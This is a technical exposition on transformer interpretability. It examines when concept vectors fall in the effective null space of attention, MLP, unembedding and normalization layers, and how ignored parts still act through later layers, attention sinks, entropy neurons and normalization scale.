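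In *SAKI-RoPE*, Zhang (2026) calculated the query-key products of all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The median stable rank was 27.7 out of 128, but the median number of directions needed for 99% of the energy was 106. In *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, Lee (2026) found similar values in three other models with heads of size 128, where 90% of the energy took 66 to 75 directions and 99% took 102 to 107. The two papers' numbers agree, although Lee calls the spectra flat and Zhang calls them heavy-tailed. In Lee's three models, the largest singular value holds about 4% of the energy, compared with 0.8% in a perfectly flat spectrum. That 4% share corresponds to a stable rank of about 25, close to Zhang's median.

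Using effective rank at the 99% level instead of exact rank increases the space a single head ignores from 3,968 to about 3,990 dimensions, which makes little difference to most claims.

*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) argued that weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training, lowers the rank of both the query-key and value-output products. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) tested this on newer models and found that both products stayed close to full rank at the usual strength. At ten times that strength, the pseudo-rank of the query-key product in a one-billion-parameter model fell by about half, but that of the value-output product hardly changed. A null space measured in one model may therefore not carry over to another that has the same dimensions but was trained with different settings.

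### Choosing the threshold

The threshold matters much more for a whole layer than for one head, partly because of the shape of the stacked matrix. Staats and colleagues compare trained weights against the Marchenko-Pastur law, which describes the singular values of large random matrices. For a random matrix with 28,672 rows and 4,096 columns, the shape of Llama's stacked gate and up matrices, the law predicts that the smallest singular value is about 45% of the largest, so no direction comes close to being ignored. For a square random matrix, the shape of the 4,096 stacked query rows, the singular values extend almost to zero. About 77% of the directions then hold 99% of the energy, so a 99% threshold counts the other 940 or so dimensions as ignored, even though the matrix is untrained and has full rank.

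*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* tracked the whole-layer attention matrices of a 12-layer model through training. Their 99%-energy rank was only about 590 at random initialization and fell to between 550 and 575 after 30,000 steps. Training thus changed the rank little, and comparing a trained matrix with a random one of the same shape helps separate that change from the effect of the threshold. *SiNGER* avoids a threshold by taking a fixed number of directions with the smallest singular values, but it returns a "null space" of the requested size for every matrix, even one that ignores nothing.

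A small singular value is also weak evidence that a direction is unimportant, because the reader's response is the singular value times the distance the state moves along that direction. If states typically move by 50 along a direction with σ = 0.1, the response is 5. A movement of 1 along a direction with σ = 2 produces a smaller response of 2.

Staats and colleagues tested this in Pythia, an open research model, by sorting each matrix's singular values into ten groups by size and setting one group to zero at a time. In the MLP's up matrices, removing the smallest tenth harmed next-token prediction more than removing groups from the middle. The states varied noticeably along the directions with these small singular values. Treating those directions as an effective null space would therefore discard something the model uses.

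Zhang's main experiment supports the same conclusion for attention. It reduced each key in Llama-3.1-8B from 128 numbers to 32 and tested how many of the 64 tokens to which a head attends most could still be found. Keeping the 32 directions along which the keys varied most recovered 75% of these tokens in the median head, compared with 37% for the 32 strongest directions of the weights.

The null space should not be defined by what varies on real text, though, because a head can still respond to directions that are often dormant there. Lee measured the attention scores on passages from five books and found that 10 or 11 components held 90% of their energy in the three larger models, far fewer than the 66 to 75 directions in the weights. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) reports that in the final layer of a pretrained model, most heads' value vectors filled less than half of the available dimensions. When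 training added new vectors in front of the input to improve the model's reasoning, 80% of the new vectors' energy lay outside the space that the original value vectors had filled.

Choosing τ based on the size of the edit is more useful. After division by the root mean square, a state in Llama-3.1-8B has a length of √4096 = 64, so a step of 20% of the state's length is a vector of length 12.8. With τ = 0.05, the response to the ignored part is at most 12.8 × 0.05 = 0.64. We can compare this with how much the reader's output differs between ordinary texts and lower τ if 0.64 is large by comparison. Reporting the share read at several thresholds also helps, since a conclusion that holds at only one of them is fragile.

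The share is a limited measure of a concept vector's influence, because a large effect can pass through a single direction. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied heads in GPT-2 small that stop a later head from copying a repeated name. Each head's value-output product has 64 nonzero singular values, and setting just one of them to zero generally weakened the later head's preference for the correct name by 7% to 14%. A concept vector with only a tiny part of its length along such a direction could still influence the output through it.

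### What softmax ignores in addition

The scores that the unembedding produces are called logits, and softmax turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same number c to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of softmax by exp(c), so the probabilities stay the same. A reader made up of the unembedding and softmax therefore ignores every vector that changes all logits equally, including vectors that the unembedding matrix does not map to zero.

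For example, suppose a vocabulary of three tokens has the unembedding rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2). The null space of this matrix contains only the zero vector. But adding (1, 0) to the state raises all three logits by 1, so the probabilities don't change. We can find such vectors by subtracting the average row, here (1, 1), from every row. This gives (0, −1), (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the null space of the new matrix contains (1, 0). Yamagiwa and colleagues also subtract the average row before they compare unembedding vectors with the spaces that heads use.

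This step can add at most one dimension to the exact null space. If two vectors both raise every logit by 1, their difference changes none of them, so it was already in the null space of the original matrix. To add a dimension in Llama-3.1-8B, a vector with 4,096 coordinates would need exactly the same nonzero dot product with all 128,256 rows, which is unlikely.

Vectors that raise all logits by nearly the same amount matter more in practice than vectors that do so exactly. So do directions that barely change the logits, which GPT-2's unembedding has. Raising all 128,256 of Llama's logits by 1 doesn't change the probabilities, but the change in the logits has length √128,256, or about 358. Measuring the response of the raw unembedding matrix would therefore wrongly suggest that such a vector strongly affects the model's predictions.

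Lee relies on the same property for attention scores, which also pass through a softmax. If we add one vector at every token position, all keys may shift by the same amount. Each query's scores then change equally, so its attention weights stay the same. In Llama the shifts only partly cancel, because the model rotates each key according to its position and divides each token's state by its own root mean square.

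## Following an ignored part to later layers and token positions

The part of a concept vector that one head or layer ignores stays in the residual stream, where other readers can still respond to it, including later layers at the same token and, through attention, later tokens.

### How the ignored part reaches the next layer

Let F(h) stand for everything a layer adds to the state h, so that h_next = h + F(h). If the layer ignores v completely, then F(h + v) = F(h), and the edited state after the layer is

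h + v + F(h + v) = h_next + v

The next layer receives v at full length. Ten such layers in a row would hand v on unchanged to the eleventh.

Usually only some of a layer's components ignore v. One head may ignore it while the MLP responds, and the state after the layer is then

h_next + v + [F(h + v) − F(h)]

The term in brackets is the layer's response, which can point in a different direction from v. Later readers receive both v and the response, so showing that they ignore v doesn't establish that v is unused.

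Because so much of the state is carried forward, the states at different layers resemble each other. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) describe in *ReSAE* how this affects sparse autoencoders, networks that break a state down into a few learned directions. Autoencoders trained one layer at a time can use capacity to represent the same carried-forward information, and replacing the states of several layers at once can produce interactions that single-layer results don't predict. Concept vectors have a simple version of this problem. If someone adds v before layer 10 and again before layer 11, layer 11's input changes by 2v plus layer 10's response to the first v. A reader with a threshold can ignore v but respond to 2v.

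### Which readers a state can reach

In a language model that generates text, each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. The table lists what reads the state at position t before a given layer and how each reader can affect a prediction at a later position.

| Reader at position t | What a change there can alter | Route to a prediction at a later position |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Which tokens position t draws on | Through keys and values at t in a later layer |
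| Keys | How much attention t receives from itself and later positions | Direct, in the same layer |
| Values | What t and later positions copy from t | Direct, in the same layer |
| MLP | What the MLP adds to the state at t | Through keys and values at t in a later layer |
| Unembedding, after the last layer | The prediction of the token after t | None |

Generation adds another route to later positions, because the token the model outputs at position t becomes its input at position t + 1.

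Suppose we add a vector at the tenth token of a 50-token prompt, before layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B (layers numbered 1 to 32), and want to know whether it changes the prediction of token 51. The keys and values at the tenth token can pass the vector on in layers 20 to 32, through 104 key matrices and 104 value matrices. The queries and the MLP at the tenth token matter only in layers 20 to 31, because no later attention step can move what they add in layer 32 to token 50.

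If we add the vector just before layer 32 instead, only that layer's keys and values can carry it to token 50. With the normalization scale held fixed, at least half of the stream's dimensions at the tenth token have no effect on these keys and values, and so no effect on the prediction. Changes made at the tenth token after layer 32's attention step don't affect the prediction at all. If we add the vector just before layer 31, that layer's queries and MLP can also affect the prediction, and they have enough rows to respond to every dimension. So how much of a vector is unused depends on the layer and position where we add it, even if the vector and the output measure stay the same.

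A head can also turn a direction that the unembedding ignores into one that it reads. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes this value route for a one-layer model without MLPs. A vector v at an earlier token changes the scores for the next token by

(attention weight) × W_U W_O W_V v

where W_U is the unembedding matrix. This is the change with the attention weight held fixed.

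Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the unembedding returns the first coordinate as the score, and an attention head copies the second coordinate into the first. The vector (0, 1) is in the null space of the unembedding. But the head maps it to (1, 0), so if a later token attends to the vector's position with a weight of 0.3, adding the vector raises the later token's score by 0.3.

### Adding a vector at one position or at all of them

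The keys give the clearest example of why the position matters. Consider one head, and let a = W_Q v and b = W_K v be the changes that v makes to a query and a key. If we add v at every position, the score between the query at position i and the key at position j becomes

(q_i + a)·(k_j + b) = q_i·k_j + a·k_j + q_i·b + a·b

The last two terms don't depend on j, so they shift all of query i's scores by the same amount, and softmax cancels them. If we add v at only one position, b appears in only one key, and that token gains or loses attention relative to the others.

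The cancellation is exact only if the model has no rotary position encoding and normalization divides the state by the same fixed number at every position. Rotary encoding, the rotation that Llama applies to queries and keys, would make the term q_i·b vary with j.

Suppose queries, keys and values are single numbers. The current query is 1, and it can attend to three tokens, whose keys are 0, 1 and 2.

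| Edit | Scores | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2 | 9%, 24%, 67% |
| Add 2 to every key | 2, 3, 4 | 9%, 24%, 67% |
| Add 2 to the first key only | 2, 1, 2 | 42%, 16%, 42% |
| Add 2 to every key and −1 to the query | 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

The last row shows the effect of the term a·k_j, which softmax doesn't cancel. A vector that changes the queries changes the attention weights even if we add it at every token position.

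Changes to the values don't cancel either. The attention weights add up to 1, so raising every value by 5 raises the head's output by 5, whatever the weights are. In the unedited example, raising only the first token's value by 5 raises the output by 0.45, because that token's attention weight is 9%.

Under the two assumptions, adding v at every position has the same effect on a head as adding bias terms, the fixed vectors that some models add to all queries, keys and values. Results about bias terms therefore apply here. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) splits the score into the same four terms and concludes that the key bias can always be removed. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, also prove that the key bias is redundant, and their experiments on language tasks support the view that the value bias matters more than the query bias.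 *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) points out that queries and keys differ in this respect only because softmax compares the keys for one query. If softmax compared the queries for one key, the query bias would drop out instead. The theorem on these biases in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) is stated only for attention without normalization.

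Suppose that every query matrix in a layer maps v to zero but some key matrices don't. Adding v at all positions leaves the layer's attention weights unchanged, so v is in the behavioral null space of those weights. Adding it at only one position generally changes them. Steering only the tokens that the model generates, a common intermediate case, shifts their keys but not the prompt's, so the model may attend more to its own output and less to the prompt, or the reverse. Some steering methods are designed to prevent such changes in attention.

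The cancellation also applies only to v itself. The first layer's response to v usually differs from token to token because the tokens have different states, so it shifts the next layer's keys unequally, even though v still shifts them all equally.

### Signals between heads in different layers

A transformer can write a signal in one layer and use it several layers later. Merullo and colleagues traced such signals in GPT-2 small in 2024. Their test sentences had the form "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier research had identified the heads involved. A head in layer 3 detects repeated tokens, four heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on which name to avoid, and a head in layer 9 copies the other name.

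To find the connections in the weights, they used a score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed. For a matrix W₁ that writes to the stream and a matrix W₂ that reads from it, the score is

‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is zero if W₂ ignores everything that W₁ writes. For whole heads it was mostly noise, and heads known to work together didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

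Splitting each head's value-output product into its 64 singular components, each of which writes along a single direction, made the connections visible. One component of a head in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above the average of that head's components. The signals about which name to avoid took up one dimension per head, and those about repetition took up two. No comparable signal was found in the one case where a later head reads through its keys.

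They then ran the model on 200 sentences, half with each name order. When they replaced a layer 8 head's output with a multiple of its signal direction, the multiple determined whether the copying head avoided the first or the second name, regardless of the sentence. Random heads and other components had no such effect. Swapping the signals between matched sentences removed 97.5% of the difference between the two names' scores, but the model switched its answer in only 35% of cases.

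In another experiment, a signal stored at one token affected the model at a later one. Merullo and colleagues added a vector from the two repetition dimensions at one of the first two names, just before the heads in layers 7 and 8. This changed which name the layer-9 head attended to at the end of the sentence. Someone who checked only the model's prediction right after the edited name would have missed this effect.

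The components that mattered here were the best connected, not the strongest. The copying head's preference for the right name, measured as a difference in attention, averaged about 0.7. It was still about 0.3 when the researchers kept only the best-connected component of each avoidance head, but fell to 0.04 when they kept only the component with the largest singular value.

A strong connection in the weights doesn't guarantee an effect on a given task either. Another head in layer 8 has a component with a very strong connection to the copying head, but removing it lowered the preference by less than 0.01. This head seems to mark words that would plausibly continue the text, a function that these sentences hardly test.

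The experiments show that the signals reach later heads and work there, but not that the layers in between ignore them. They were also run on a small model from 2019, though Pythia-160m has a similar but simpler arrangement. The score can't be calculated directly for queries and keys with rotary encoding, because the rotation comes between the two matrices.

Later work found related structure in Llama-70B, a much larger model that does use this encoding. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) decomposed the query-key products of heads that pick out the list items meeting a condition. A small number of components from these heads reached 0.766 on the paper's measure of causal effect, and 0.752 on data unlike those used to select them. According to *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), two tokens exchange information through a head only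 if they jointly activate a strong pair of query and key directions and the content also lies along a strong value direction. A head's value matrix may therefore respond to part of a concept vector at one token without affecting later tokens, because none of them attends to that token.

Some directions have many readers. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) scores each direction in the residual stream by how strongly the matrices of all the attention heads read or write it, and finds leading directions that most heads share. The map leaves out MLP neurons, so a low score doesn't show that a direction is unused.

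### Signals that the unembedding barely reads

The logit lens is a popular way to interpret a vector in the middle of a network. It multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix to show which tokens the vector favors, so it barely detects a vector in the unembedding's effective null space. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) examined whether Llama 2 uses such vectors. The paper calls the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark", which is 256 of the 5,120 directions in the 13-billion-parameter model's residual stream.

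Cancedda removed selected directions from the state after one layer, or from the output of one MLP, and measured how well the model then predicted 405 English texts (13,268 tokens). When he filtered the output of the MLP in layer 3 (counting from 0), the predictions stayed poor until the filter let the dark directions through.

The reason was an attention sink. Softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1, even when there is no useful information to retrieve. Many heads then put most of their attention on the first token, which marks the beginning of the text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the MLP in layer 3 writes a very long and almost entirely dark vector at this token. The vector attracts attention from later tokens and stays in the stream until the last few layers erase it.

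Two further experiments located the effect at the first token. In one, Cancedda exchanged the filtered part of each state with the corresponding part from another text, at the same layer and position. This disturbs every token except the first, whose state is the same in all texts. Including the dark directions in the exchange no longer made a marked difference. In the other, Cancedda filtered only the first token, and the sharp dependence on the dark directions returned.

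The size of a singular value was therefore a poor guide to which directions the model needed. When Cancedda removed the weakest 25% of directions after layer 12, apart from the dark ones, the average prediction loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. When he removed a tenth of the directions after layer 3 but kept the dark ones, the model continued a prompt about bear watching with fluent sentences about grizzly bears. When the filter instead removed what was dark for both the embedding and the unembedding, the model produced a string of letters and numbers.

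At the first token, the unembedding would barely respond to the sink vector, but the attention of later tokens depends on it. It would therefore be a serious mistake to call the vector unused because the logit lens shows nothing. This doesn't mean that all dark directions matter at every token, and the exchange experiment suggests that they matter mostly at the first.

The sink vector appears in layer 1 of the 7-billion-parameter model. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it appears in two steps, in layers 2 and 8, and is dark for the unembedding but not for the embedding. Cancedda studied only Llama 2 before instruction training and notes that other models may produce attention sinks differently or not need them.

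### Whether a vector keeps its meaning across layers

Recent evidence from MLP neurons suggests that a vector's meaning is fairly stable across layers, whereas the work on signals between particular heads might suggest that it varies with the heads that read it in each layer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, studied what each neuron contributes to the model's output. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. A neuron can also contribute the same thing in unrelated contexts. One in layer 28 of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B adds the token "John" both when a prompt concerns a program for cracking passwords and when it concerns who wrote a Gospel.

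The finding bears on concept vectors because a neuron's output is always its activation times one fixed vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. If such vectors mean roughly the same thing in most layers, a vector written early can still have its usual effect late in the network.

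This is compatible with early layers ignoring the vector. If layers 5 to 14 ignore v at every position that can read it, adding v before layer 5 or before layer 15 produces exactly the same states from layer 15 onward, and so the same output. A stable meaning across layers therefore makes it more plausible that a part no early layer reads still matters later. But it doesn't show whether the early layers read that part, since they could also respond to it in ways that leave the meaning roughly intact.

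The finding also may not hold for every ignored part of a concept vector. Training shaped the vectors that neurons write, but the ignored part is what remains after a projection and may not resemble anything the model normally writes. The finding is also limited to "most layers," so the ignored part may fall among the exceptions.

A vector with a stable meaning can still have different readers in different contexts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They found that each neuron has a small number of computational roles, which differ in how the neuron interacts with other components. Most neurons have only one role or one that clearly dominates. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. They chose these activations separately for each run, so a neuron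 that hardly matters for one text may be needed for another.

Adding the ignored part at different layers is a more direct check than extrapolating from neurons. One run adds it before layer 5 and another adds it before layer 15, at the same positions and with the same length. If the outputs differ, some layer from 5 to 14 responded to it. If the outputs match each other but differ from the unedited output, layers 15 onward use the part, whether or not the earlier layers do.

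## Checking what layer normalization removes and rescales

The calculations so far have held the normalization scale fixed, but an edit changes that scale in a real run. Adding a vector that a matrix maps to zero can therefore still change the matrix's output by making the state longer or shorter.

Two types of normalization are common. Llama, Qwen and Gemma use RMSNorm, which returns Gh / rms(h), as in the weight calculation for Llama. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm:

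LayerNorm(h) = G(h − m**1**) / s + β

Here m is the mean of the state's coordinates, s is their standard deviation, and **1** is the all-ones vector. G again contains the gains, and β is a learned bias. We can neglect the small constant that both types include to prevent division by zero.

### The direction that LayerNorm removes

Adding 5 to every coordinate of a state raises the mean by 5. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so its output doesn't change. This holds for every state and every multiple of the all-ones vector, so these multiples all belong to the behavioral null space of any reader that gets its input through a LayerNorm.

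Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, explain that LayerNorm removes the state's component along the all-ones vector and rescales what remains to length √d, where d is the number of dimensions. The gains and bias come afterwards and can't recover the removed component.

In a model like GPT-2, every component, including the unembedding, reads the residual stream through a LayerNorm. Adding any multiple of the all-ones vector to the residual stream therefore doesn't change the network's output on any input. This is a rare case in which a direction is "unused" without further conditions.

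For a reader behind a LayerNorm, the weight calculation should use WG(I − **11**ᵀ/d), the matrix that acts on the state, instead of WG. This matrix is WG with each row's mean subtracted from that row. With gains of 1, the reader [1 1 0] from the three-dimensional example becomes [1/3 1/3 −2/3], and the share of (2, 1, 3) in its reading space falls from 32% to 11%. The correction removes only one dimension, so its effect is usually much smaller in a stream with thousands of dimensions.

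RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so a reader in Llama can respond to the all-ones vector as it can to any other. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models, two of which use RMSNorm. They found that in all seven, the states were on average at right angles to the all-ones vector, and so contained little of it. Readers may still respond if someone adds this vector, so its near absence from the states doesn't make it safe to edit along.

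### The direction that normalization ignores at one state

Multiplying the state by a positive number also leaves the output of both types of normalization unchanged. For example, doubling h doubles rms(h), so h/rms(h) stays the same. Doubling h is the same as adding the vector h to the state h. More generally, adding th to this state leaves the output of RMSNorm unchanged for every t > −1. At t = −1 the state becomes zero, and for t < −1 it points the opposite way.

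This set depends on the state. Adding the same vector to a state that points in a different direction turns that state and changes the normalized output. Only the zero vector leaves RMSNorm's full output unchanged at two states that aren't multiples of each other. For LayerNorm, only multiples of the all-ones vector do.

Rescaling the state also leaves only the component directly behind the normalization unaffected, because the residual stream carries the rescaled state forward. If a layer adds the vector o to the state h, the next layer normally receives h + o. If we double h first, the layer still adds o, and the next layer receives 2h + o. After normalization, this is the same as h + o/2, so the edit has halved the layer's contribution relative to the rest of the state. Rescaling leaves the output of the whole remaining network unchanged only if it happens right before the final normalization.

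The Jacobian shows the same thing for small steps. With ĥ = h/‖h‖ and gains of 1, RMSNorm returns √d ĥ, and its Jacobian is

J = (√d / ‖h‖)(I − ĥĥᵀ)

The matrix I − ĥĥᵀ removes the part of a step that lies along the state h, so the local null space of RMSNorm is the line through h. Because of the factor 1/‖h‖, a step of a given length has less effect on a longer state. For LayerNorm, we first subtract the mean from h and then use I − **11**ᵀ/d − ĥĥᵀ, which also removes the all-ones direction.

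### How an ignored part can act through the scale

Let a, b and c be vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and let the state be h = 4a + 3b, which has length 5. The reader divides the state by its length (we omit the constant factor √d) and returns the coefficient of a, which is 4/5.

Adding 12c to the state leaves the coefficient of a at 4, and the reader's matrix maps c to zero. But the state's length becomes √(16 + 9 + 144) = 13, so the reader returns 4/13.

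If the model is choosing between two tokens whose logits differ by 5 times the reader's output, the difference falls from 4 to about 1.54, and the probability of the preferred token falls from 0.98 to 0.82.

| Added to 4a + 3b | Length of the new state | Reader's output | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| c | 5.10 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| 12c | 13 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| −12c | 13 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
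| 3b | 7.21 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| −3b | 4 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| −6b | 5 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

With the scale held at 5, the reader returns 4/5 in every row, so each vector's direct effect is zero and the whole change in the reader's output comes from the scale.

A derivative would not reveal the effect of 12c. For a small step tc, the first-order change in the reader's output is t times

a·Jc = (1/5)[a·c − (a·ĥ)(ĥ·c)] = 0

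The first term is zero because c is in the reader's null space, and the second is zero because c is at right angles to h. The exact output is 4/√(25 + t²), which is roughly (4/5)(1 − t²/50) for small t. The drop is therefore proportional to the square of the step when the step is small. The output barely changes at t = 1 and falls by more than half at t = 12.

The reader's matrix also maps the vector b to zero, but adding b has a first-order effect on the output because the state already contains 3b. Since ĥ·b is 3/5, the first-order change per unit of b is −(1/5)(4/5)(3/5), or about −0.1. Adding b lengthens the state, and subtracting a little shortens it. Subtracting 6b turns the state into 4a − 3b, which again has length 5, so the output doesn't change.

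In general, if a matrix behind RMSNorm maps v to zero, adding v multiplies the matrix's output by

‖h‖ / ‖h + v‖

The effect depends only on the length of v and its dot product with h, not on what concept v represents. If v is perpendicular to h and r times as long, the factor is 1/√(1 + r²). A step 20% as long as h reduces everything the matrix returns by about 2%. A step as long as h reduces it by 29%, and 12c, which is 2.4 times as long as h, reduces it by 62%.

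The same factor applies to every reader after the normalization. In an attention head without bias terms, a longer state at the current position shrinks the query and therefore all its scores, which spreads the attention more evenly. For any of these readers to ignore v exactly, ‖h + v‖ would have to equal ‖h‖ at every state h where the matrix's output isn't zero. A fixed vector will hardly ever satisfy this on real text, so a claim that a reader ignores v needs a tolerance.

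### Neurons that work by lengthening the state

Language models use this mechanism themselves. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last MLP that have large output weights but hardly affect the logits directly. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so these seemed unlikely to be useless. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons, because entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over tokens.

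Stolfo and colleagues found that the 768 singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding, sorted from largest to smallest, drop sharply to nearly zero around number 755. About a dozen directions therefore form an effective null space, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively along them. Writing there lengthens the state without directly changing the logits much, but the final LayerNorm then scales the whole state down, which shrinks the logits.

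To test this, the researchers fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured the absolute change in prediction loss over 25,600 tokens of web text. They first let LayerNorm respond to the edit, which gives the total effect, then repeated the measurement with LayerNorm's denominator held at its value from the unedited run, which gives the direct effect. The two effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly selected neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons, where the direct effect was in some cases only a small fraction of the total.

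Shrinking all the logits by the same factor makes the model less confident without changing the order of the tokens. One of these neurons, number 2378 in the last layer, seems to act as a hedge, slightly raising the loss when the model is right and preventing very large losses when it is confidently wrong. The neuron is also active on repeated text, where the next token is easy to predict. In an experiment with 100-token passages that each appeared twice, keeping the neuron at its average level during the repetition reduced the entropy by up to 70%.

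The scale accounts for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. The researchers don't know why the models differ. They found that training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, lowered the smallest singular values of the unembedding in a small Pythia model. This could encourage entropy neurons to form.

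### What happens in a model without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work through the scale, they should stop working when the scale is fixed. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built models that make this testable. They replaced the denominator of each LayerNorm in GPT-2 with a fixed average, one LayerNorm at a time, and continued training to let the model adapt. The resulting models predict text only slightly worse than the originals.

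In the original GPT-2 Medium, fixing the three strongest entropy neurons at their average activation lowered prediction entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only about 0.1%. Doing the same in the version without LayerNorm changed neither. A control model that had the same additional training but kept LayerNorm still showed the effect, though more weakly.

The weights alone would not have revealed the difference. In the model without LayerNorm, the same neurons still had large output weights and wrote mostly into the effective null space of the unembedding, but they could not act through the LayerNorm scale. The result doesn't fully generalize, since removing the top three neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family, shifted its confidence in the opposite direction.

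The scale also matters for components larger than single neurons. Baroni and colleagues removed the output of each attention head in GPT-2 Small from the final state and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. Estimates of this change that held the final scale fixed were off by 49% of the average size of the true change. In the model without LayerNorm, the error was zero, as it must be. The error in the probabilities may be smaller than the error in this single logit, because softmax cancels any change shared by all the logits.

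They also tested whether LayerNorm is the main reason that derivatives poorly estimate the effect of replacing a state with one from another prompt. The estimates were no better in the model without LayerNorm, so other nonlinear steps must cause much of the error. LayerNorm seemed like a possible main cause because the Jacobian above maps any change along the state itself to zero. Given this result, freezing the scale won't make a local null space reliable for large edits.

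### Removing a vector also changes the scale

Many experiments remove a component from the state instead of adding one. This usually reduces the state's norm, so layer normalization scales up what remains. If the state is 4a + 3b + 12c and we remove 12c as unused, the norm falls from 13 to 5 and the reader's output rises from 4/13 to 4/5. The model becomes more confident, although the reader's matrix does not respond to c.

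Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that the final layer normalization contributes to self-repair in experiments that remove attention heads. Self-repair means that removing a component changes the output less than its direct contribution would suggest, because something later in the network compensates. Rushing and Nanda had expected later heads and MLPs to account for nearly all of it.

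Let S be the final denominator before the removal and S′ the one after it. For a head whose output goes straight to the final normalization, the correct token's logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct contribution)

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head lowers the denominator so that S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution because it applies to the entire logit.

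Rushing and Nanda measured the two denominators for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest. The denominator decreased for 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on another text, for 99% when they used its average output, and for all of them when they used zeros. This is probably because the head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the state, so removing it makes the state shorter.

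Averaged over many layers and several models, normalization made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution. The paper also describes this figure as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity, and warns that the number is mainly evidence that the effect exists. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and the calculation limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%. The same mechanism applies to RMSNorm. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalization scale during such experiments, or at least not replacing outputs with zeros.

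### When the small singular directions act directly

Entropy neurons act through the scale, but not everything in an effective null space does. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, held the scale fixed and changed the final state along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, replacing its component in these directions with the average over other texts. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length in random directions.

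In all ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, the edits along the small singular directions moved the logits less than the random edits did, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. Letting the layer normalization scale respond to the edits made little difference. The change in the prediction was 1.00 to 1.21 times as large as with the scale fixed, across texts, positions and models.

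This happens because a singular value measures the change in the logits with every token in the vocabulary weighted equally, while the prediction depends mostly on the few tokens that are plausible in the context. After "She poured the milk into the", these might be "cup" and "glass". A vector that slightly raises the logit of "cup" and lowers that of "glass" hardly changes the 100,000 or more logits as a whole, but it can change which of the two words is more probable. Xu found that the two most probable tokens differ along the small singular directions far more than two random tokens do.

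These results are compatible with those for GPT-2 Small because the two studies looked at different sets of directions. The dozen directions in GPT-2 Small have singular values near zero, whereas the bottom 5% in Xu's models mostly have values that are small but not negligible. The two Qwen models also have two or three directions with values near zero, and when Xu left these out, the change in the prediction rose from about 4 to about 8 times that of random edits. Directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero therefore have little direct effect, but others in the bottom 5% can have a large one. In the typical text, though, the loss rose about as much as with random edits, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the average difference.

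Entropy neurons don't act purely through the scale either. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested models on prompts that contradict what they learned in training, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Fixing 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 at their average activation changed its answer from "English" to "Japanese". Such switches were rare. Only 0.4% of answers based on the model's own knowledge changed to copying the prompt, compared with 0.2% for random sets of neurons. Among answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge, 2.5% changed to copying the prompt, compared with 0.3% for random sets.

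The corresponding figure for Llama-3-8B was 6.2%. Its final normalization and unembedding have no bias terms, so a change of scale multiplies all its logits by the same positive number and can't change which token ranks highest. The switches in that model must therefore come from the neurons' small direct effects. Tighidet and colleagues also found that the model's entropy neurons have relatively small output weights, so looking for large weights isn't a reliable way to find them.

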